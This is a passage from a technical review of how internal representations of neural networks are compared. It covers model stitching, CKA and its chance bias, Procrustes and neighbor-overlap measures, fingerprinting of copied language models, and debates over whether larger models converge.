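Their remedy is to fit the joining layer on synthetic inputs. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations are nearly the same as for the image. They fit the layer on these inputs, with the second network's own response to them as the target, and then test it on normal images. If the two networks discard different information, the second responds differently to the synthetic inputs than to the images, and the fit suffers. Under this test, agreement with the pixel-reading network soon fell to chance. Two ordinary networks trained from different seeds agreed much better than that, but clearly less than a network agreed with itself, although standard stitching had made them look nearly interchangeable. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent standard exists for deciding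 which version of stitching is right.

Inserting the same joining layer into a single network controls for the layer's own contribution. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this control with large vision transformers trained on different data and with different objectives, including DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, which learns from images with captions. They trained the joining layer first to reproduce the receiving network's final features, then on the task. The accuracies below are for satellite images.

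| Networks joined | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 to itself | 41.5% | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP 2 to itself | 50.5% | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 | 59.8% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP 2 to DINOv2 | 53.8% | 69.6% | 72.2% |

In the two self-joined rows, networks joined to themselves at early layers do just as badly as different networks joined there. The low accuracy therefore doesn't establish that early layers are the least compatible, which would be the reverse of the usual claim. Mai and colleagues point out that the training signal has to travel back through many frozen layers to reach an early join, so at least part of the trend comes from the difficulty of training. Stitching accuracy is no more comparable across depths than CKA is.

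### Permutation, rotation and regression

A map can also be fitted directly between two sets of activations. The rest of the receiving network isn't run, so the map can't score well by exploiting it. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) fits such maps for ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19, each trained on ImageNet from different seeds. It uses three kinds of map, each more flexible than the last. A permutation can only pair up neurons, a rotation (the Procrustes method) can also mix them without stretching, and linear regression can use any weighted sums. The score is the correlation between the mapped activations and the real ones on held-out images.

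Agreement between seeds fell with depth under the regression, rotation and permutation maps. Rotation scored almost as high as regression, and deep layers still scored above 0.5 under these two looser maps. Permutation scores were lower and dropped substantially with depth. The table shows each network's lowest and highest layer scores before and after a random rotation of one network's activations.

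| Network | Permutation score | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

A random rotation lowered the scores, which would not happen if the networks shared only their overall geometry. Individual neurons in these networks therefore partly correspond across seeds. In vision transformers, the rotation had no noticeable effect, but agreement also fell with depth, at least for the CLS token.

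Untrained networks agreed less than trained ones. Training raised the average rotation score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half, though agreement in the very first convolutional layers changed little or fell slightly. The late layers agree least, but more of their agreement comes from training.

Most of the increase came within the first epoch. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the shared images and architecture drive it, and that the final solution to the task contributes little. That seems too strong to me, because an epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million labelled images, and a model could learn much of the task from them.

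The researchers also tested 17 sets of unfamiliar images, such as photographs redrawn in another style. Early layers agreed across seeds about as well as they did on ordinary images, but late layers agreed less. Late layers agreed least on the sets where the networks were least accurate, perhaps because the networks made different mistakes. Comparing two seeds only on familiar photographs may therefore understate how much they diverge.

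### Rankings of similarity indexes

Several groups have tried to rank these measures. The largest comparison, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), ran 24 measures through six tests on vision, language and graph networks (which process data such as citation links). Two tests check whether networks trained from different seeds also differ more in accuracy or in their individual answers when a measure scores them as less similar. Three check whether a measure can tell apart groups of networks trained with different labels, different misleading shortcuts or different alterations of the inputs. The last checks whether layers of one network become less similar the farther apart they are.

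Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The table shows results for BERT on film reviews and ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. Jaccard similarity, the best measure for vision overall, is the overlap between an input's nearest neighbors in the two representations. The rows on accuracy, answers and layer distance show rank correlations, and the other rows show how well the groups separate, with 1 as a perfect result.

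| Test | BERT: CKA | BERT: Procrustes | BERT: Jaccard | ResNet: CKA | ResNet: Procrustes | ResNet: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of seeds | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Answers of seeds | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered inputs | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
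| Layer distance | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

CKA is good at ordering layers by depth, as in the 2019 matching test. It is much worse at predicting which seeds will behave differently, as are competing measures. Five of the six *ReSi* tests use only the last hidden layer, so the ranking doesn't show which index to trust for early layers. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) still uses *ReSi*, with the same design, to test new measures.

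Other rankings of similarity measures depend just as much on what is being tested. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tests how well a measure separates pairs of models within a family from pairs across families. RSA did best, with a separation of 3.95 standard deviations, followed by a soft matching of neurons (3.59), Procrustes (3.03) and linear regression (2.02). *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) finds that CCA measures also separate families poorly, possibly because linearly decodable information is much the same across families. When Balogh and Jelasity reran the tests of Ding and colleagues on image classifiers, Procrustes lost its earlier advantage, and direct matching scored by accuracy was the most consistent measure.

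The choice of index matters most for close comparisons. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026), RSA, CKA and Procrustes rank 27 audio representations similarly, but the agreement drops markedly when the untrained controls are excluded, and CKA changes the trained models' ranks the most. Some agreement between measures also follows from the mathematics. *Contravariance Theory* proves that regularized regression must predict well when CKA is close to 1, so a good regression score adds little information in that case. Similarly, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds stitching error in terms of kernel alignment. Independent methods are most useful when CKA is moderate or low.

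### Findings that several methods share

The evidence that corresponding layers match is broadest for convolutional networks trained from different seeds. They match under CKA and under direct matching scored by distance. Kapoor and colleagues also find the match using rotations and neuron matching, both across seeds and between ResNets and VGG networks. An exception is Balogh and Jelasity's test, where Procrustes scored only 19%. This may be because their formula doesn't equalize the overall size of the activations, whereas Kapoor and colleagues use correlations, which aren't affected by it. For vision transformers, the evidence is mixed. CKA identified the right layer only about a third of the time in small vision transformers, perhaps because neighboring layers are so alike, but Kapoor and colleagues found an orderly correspondence using CLS tokens.

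Agreement also falls with depth under measures other than CKA, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. This pattern is less general in language models, where Kapoor and colleagues found high agreement between seeds at every layer of a small Pythia model.

Stitching and CKA lead to different conclusions mainly about how much the divergence of late layers matters. A stitched network can usually classify images from another network's late activations, even where CKA is low. Because the joining layer can transform those activations, this shows little more than that they contain class information in an accessible form. Low CKA and successful stitching are compatible because late layers can arrange images differently and still separate the same classes.

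Stitching and mapping studies mostly compare convolutional networks with each other or transformers with each other, so the claim that the two types differ in internal structure still depends mainly on CKA heatmaps and on the neighbor-based comparison by Mahaut and Baroni.

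## Large language models across families and sizes, 2023 to 2026

The ten language models in the 2020 comparison had at most 24 layers, while some current models have 80. Studies of these newer models have added the claims that models from different developers form similar representations at the same relative depth, and that larger models are more alike than smaller ones. The evidence for both claims depends on choices researchers make before computing a score.

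### Tokens, prompts and layer pairs

Models from different families usually split text into different tokens, so their rows of activations don't correspond. Most studies therefore reduce each text to a single row, as with translations, by taking the activations at its last token or averaging over all its tokens.

The last token can draw on the whole text, but in the upper layers its activations mainly serve to predict the next word. Averaging activations over all tokens reflects the words more evenly, but the result can be distorted by text length. Many models develop an enormous activation at the first token that is nearly the same for every text. Centering removes its effect on the averages if all texts have the same length. When lengths vary, averaging divides this activation by a different number for each text, so length alone can become a dominant component.

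The choice of prompts matters just as much. Wu and Khosla found an average RSA score of 0.48 over varied sentences but only 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form and different words. Lists of nonwords still gave 0.31, so agreement at that level doesn't require understanding. When Wu and Khosla altered the sentences given to one model, swapping who did what to whom hardly lowered agreement, but adding or removing a negation cut it from 0.43 to 0.18.

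When models differ in depth, it isn't obvious which layers to compare. Researchers can compare only the last layers, pair layers by relative depth (layer 16 of 32 with layer 40 of 80), or search all pairs for the highest score. Pairing by relative depth assumes that such layers correspond, and testing that assumption requires the full heatmap of scores for all layer pairs.

### Eleven models with 7 billion parameters

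*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven freely available models of about this size, including Llama, Falcon, Pythia and BLOOM. It used the last layer's representation of the final token on Winogrande, which tests common sense with fill-in-the-blank sentences, and HumanEval, which consists of programming problems. The main results use Procrustes distance, neighbor overlap and two other measures, and a supplementary comparison that added CKA gave similar results.

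Some models stood out, but which ones depended on the measure. On Winogrande, Falcon was unlike the others by Procrustes distance and neighbor overlap, while GPT-J and OPT stood out on the other two measures. The average rank correlation between the measures was 0.35 on Winogrande and 0.65 on HumanEval. Changing the task made as much difference as changing the measure, since scores on the two benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.34. GPT-J, for instance, had an ordinary Procrustes score on Winogrande but was dissimilar to the other models on code.

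A claim that Llama is more like Falcon than like Pythia needs to specify the task and the similarity measure. The study covers only last layers, so it doesn't show whether earlier layers correspond.

### Matching by relative depth

The clearest CKA result comes from two models of the same family. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which have 32 and 40 layers respectively, on HumanEval. The paper gives no numbers, but the highest scores in its heatmap lie almost layer by layer along the diagonal. Linear maps between two sizes of Qwen 2.5 had also worked best at equal relative depth.

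For models from different developers, the best evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbors instead of CKA. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They fed each model 2,048 web texts, took the last token's activations at every layer, and found each text's ten nearest neighbors among the other texts. The score for two layers is the average share of neighbors they have in common, which would be about 0.5% by chance. Every pair of models had a statistically significant diagonal, meaning that layers at similar depths tended to share more neighbors than layers at different depths.

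One of their examples shows how specific the agreement can be. For a text about a climbing series, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten neighbors. Many of these texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the shared feature may be trivial. But layer 30 of Llama gave ten entirely different neighbors and shared six of them with layer 40 of Gemma. A single obvious feature of the texts would have produced the same neighbors at every depth.

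The example also shows that matching layers lie at only roughly the same relative depth. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the first pair of layers lies at 31% and 48% of the depth and the second at 94% and 95%. Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence of representations as stretched and squeezed to fit each architecture. Layers in vision transformers and ResNets had similarly matched in order but at different depths.

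CKA may show this order less clearly because many layers within a language model score high with one another. In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) computed heatmaps for thirteen models, comparing each model's layers only with one another, from averaged activations on 512 web texts. The table gives the percentage of layer pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8 for six of the models.

| Model | Layers | Adjacent pairs at 0.8 or above | Other pairs at 0.8 or above |
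|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 100% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 97% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 96% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 91% | 19% |

Usama and Jung emphasize that there are 3.6 to 15.9 times as many similar pairs among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones. This is mostly because a model has far more non-adjacent pairs. The share of pairs with high scores is at least as large among adjacent layers in all thirteen models. Differences between models matter more for layer matching. In SmolLM3-3B, almost any layer resembles almost any other, so the best match for a layer of another model could easily change with the choice of texts. This is much less likely with Qwen3-4B.

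*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) joined a Pythia model, a transformer, to RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model. Conditions were favorable, because both models have 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, split text in the same way and learned from the same pretraining collection. Yet average CKA was 0.05 between layers with the same number and 0.03 between other layers. The Pythia layer with the same number was the best match for only 2 of RWKV's 32 layers. For 26 of the 32, the best match was Pythia's first or last layer.

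The models still share a good deal of information. Kotama and colleagues rescaled every neuron to equal variance and fitted a linear map between same-numbered layers. On new text, the map predicted 49% of the other model's variation in one direction and 54% in the other. A few neurons with very large activations could explain why CKA is so low, as they may for Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, but the researchers didn't test this. Without the rescaling, linear prediction fit the matching layer only slightly better than other layers, with average fits of 0.87 and 0.84.

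They also trained a small network to translate activations between the two models and used it to build combined models. One that ran the first five layers of Pythia and then the last 27 of RWKV answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately as RWKV alone. No combined model was as accurate as Pythia. The researchers joined only layers with the same number, so this result doesn't show that those layers fit together better than others would.

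Layers of different transformer families seem to correspond in order, and approximately by relative depth. The evidence comes mainly from the neighbor study, and CKA adds support within families. The RWKV result covers a single pair, but it shows that two language models won't necessarily have a CKA diagonal.

### How much similarity arises by chance

Studies of large language models often use a few hundred prompts to compare layers with thousands of neurons, and CKA's upward bias is worst under these conditions. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Each input's inner product with itself is therefore much larger than with any other input, which makes both Gram matrices nearly diagonal. Two such matrices look alike even if the representations are unrelated.

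Shuffling the inputs of one model gives the size of this effect, as it did for translated sentences. Over all possible orders, the average score is

**average CKA after shuffling = √(D₁D₂) / (n − 1)**

Here n is the number of inputs, and D₁ and D₂ are the participation ratios of the two layers, the estimate of effective dimension introduced earlier. For independent Gaussian noise in two layers of d neurons, the formula gives about d/(d + n). With 8,192 neurons and 200 inputs, this chance score is 0.976, the same score that Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained in a simulation in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. With 10,000 inputs, it would still be about 0.45.

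Debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonals and makes a further small correction, brought the simulated score down to 0.001. The bias is usually much smaller for trained models than for random noise, because trained models' activations vary mainly along a few directions. If two layers each have an effective dimension of 20, the chance score with 201 inputs is only 0.10.

### Scores between unrelated models

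The level of CKA between unrelated models now matters in practice because developers want to detect unauthorized copies of their models. *REEF* (2024) proposed using CKA to do this. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, corresponding layers of Llama-2-7B and models derived from it had an average CKA of 0.993, while unrelated models scored low. The method treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated.

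Tang and colleagues found that this threshold fails for newer models. They compared seven models with no common origin, from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, using the last token of 200 TruthfulQA questions. Debiased CKA ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, from different developers, scored 0.77. The same seven architectures averaged 0.46 with random weights, so training had made the models more alike.

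The researchers then applied *REEF*'s procedure at layer 18 to the base and instruction-tuned versions of all seven models. CKA averaged 0.84 between base models and their own tuned versions, and 0.72 between unrelated models. Debiasing lowered these averages to 0.80 and 0.65, so small-sample bias explains only a small part of the high scores. The two groups still overlapped after debiasing. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly closer to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own tuned version (0.674).

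Ranking models by CKA still helps identify a model's source. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) repeated the *REEF* procedure with 34 models and looked for the source of 22 of them. The source had the highest CKA in 15 cases and was among the top three in 21.

The increase with training contradicts *Convergence Without Understanding*, in which untrained models had a higher CKA than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). That study used ordinary CKA on 800 problems. With 800 inputs, random activations of 4,096 neurons score about 0.84 by chance, so bias could have raised the untrained score a lot. Bias can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap of nearest neighbors was also higher without training, and the overlap expected by chance is below 1%. The problems come from four benchmarks with different formats, and even an untrained model may separate long problems from short ones.

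Unrelated models can therefore have quite similar representations, and the debiased scores suggest that training contributes to this. But the scores of 0.6 to 0.8 are for the last token on one set of questions and do not hold for language models in general. Pythia and RWKV scored 0.05 on other text. Even between models of similar design, the largest directions may agree much better than the details. On web text, Wu and Khosla found an RSA score of about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences and about 0.10 over only the closest pairs.

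### Similar representations, different answers

*Convergence Without Understanding*, by Usama and Chang, also examines whether models with similar representations reason alike. They compared 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They took activations at the last token of each problem and computed CKA for all 91 pairs of models.

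In the middle layers, CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906). It was also higher when both models were wrong (0.959) than when both were right (0.897). Hard problems, which at most 4 of the 14 models solved, produced higher CKA (0.897) than easy ones, which at least 10 solved (0.830).

The comparison by difficulty is the safer of the two, because the groups had similar sizes (201 and 224 problems). The paper doesn't give the number of problems on which models agreed or disagreed, and a smaller group would have a higher chance score. The CKA of 0.912 for the five problems that every model solved means very little, because with five inputs the chance score is 0.75 if each layer has an effective dimension of 3.

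The effect of difficulty also depends on the subject. Hard problems gave higher scores than easy ones in science and truthfulness, and nearly the same scores in common sense. In mathematics, hard problems gave lower scores (0.76) than easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, whereas models can solve other problems in different ways. They also found that attention spreads over more words on hard problems, which could make models behave more alike, but the evidence is only correlational.

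Depth made a much larger difference. For each model, the researchers located the first layer at which a linear classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models fell from 0.875 before that point to 0.274 after it, with a large drop in nearly every pair. However, the same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate analysis. The low figure probably depends on how the researchers divided and paired the layers, so it is weak evidence for a sharp break between reading a problem and answering it.

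A classifier trained on one model's activations predicted whether another model would be right in 66% of cases, only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the directions the classifier used changed 5.5% of answers on problems that most models solved. So the models share a little information about correctness, and it has little influence on their answers. These results are consistent with the high CKA scores, because two models can arrange the problems similarly by topic and wording, which probably account for most of the variation, and still choose different answers.

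### Do larger models grow more alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave images to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured how much the nearest neighbors overlapped. Larger models agreed more about how close inputs are to one another. Raw CKA also rises with model size.

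Size can raise CKA for reasons unrelated to convergence. Larger models have wider layers, which increases the chance score for a fixed number of inputs. They also have more layers, which raises the highest score over all layer pairs because there are more noisy scores to choose from. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, and two 80-layer models have 6,400. Some layers also have a higher effective dimension, so searching more pairs is more likely to include some with a high chance score.

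Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by calibration. They shuffled the captions many times, applied the same shuffle to every layer, and recorded the highest CKA over all layer pairs each time. The threshold c is the value that only 5% of these scores exceed. A score s then becomes

**calibrated score = (s − c) / (1 − c)**, or 0 if s is below c

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbors, with little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement of inputs. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

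In the follow-up *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the calibration itself can remove a trend. They compared 17 vision transformers with four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Parameters (billions) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
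|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

A score that rises with model size can fall after calibration because the threshold depends on the layers with the highest effective dimension, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model has a highest score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large model has 0.45 and 0.25. The calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27, so the small model now scores higher. In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size and the threshold by only 0.006, so the calibrated score still rose. In the other three families, the threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score.

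The reversal in LLaMA-1 is striking but is based on only three model sizes. Three sizes can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect trend would arise by chance one time in six. OpenLLaMA has the same limitation. Shi and colleagues also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it came out at −0.88. The order of calibrating and taking the maximum therefore can't be the only cause of the reversal.

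When the researchers used only the middle layer or only the last one, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. This result holds for activations prepared as Huh and colleagues had done, by clipping extreme values and scaling each vector to length 1. After subtracting the average chance score, the trend for BLOOMZ's middle layer was 0.70 with clipping and −1.00 without it. A few extreme activations can therefore determine whether larger BLOOMZ models look more or less like vision models.

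Neighbor overlap gives more stable trends, which calibration changed by at most 0.06 in these families, but its level depends on the number of images. When Shi and colleagues increased that number from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models, measured with ten neighbors, fell from 9.1% to 0.85%. In a larger set, the ten nearest images are closer together, so the test requires finer agreement. Relative to chance, the overlap rose, from about 2 times the chance level to about 14 times.

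*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same kind of calibration but adds minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all inputs. Shi and colleagues found that larger models share more of these links, but about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbor, so the increase may not be evidence of convergence beyond small neighborhoods.

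There is therefore fairly good evidence that neighbor overlap grows with model size, but it is still unsettled whether CKA does. Both results come from comparing language models with vision models, so neither directly shows that larger language models become more like one another. Usama and Chang's comparison on reasoning problems gives only a hint about that. When they extended it to two models with about 70 billion parameters, CKA was 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones, almost the same as among the smaller models.
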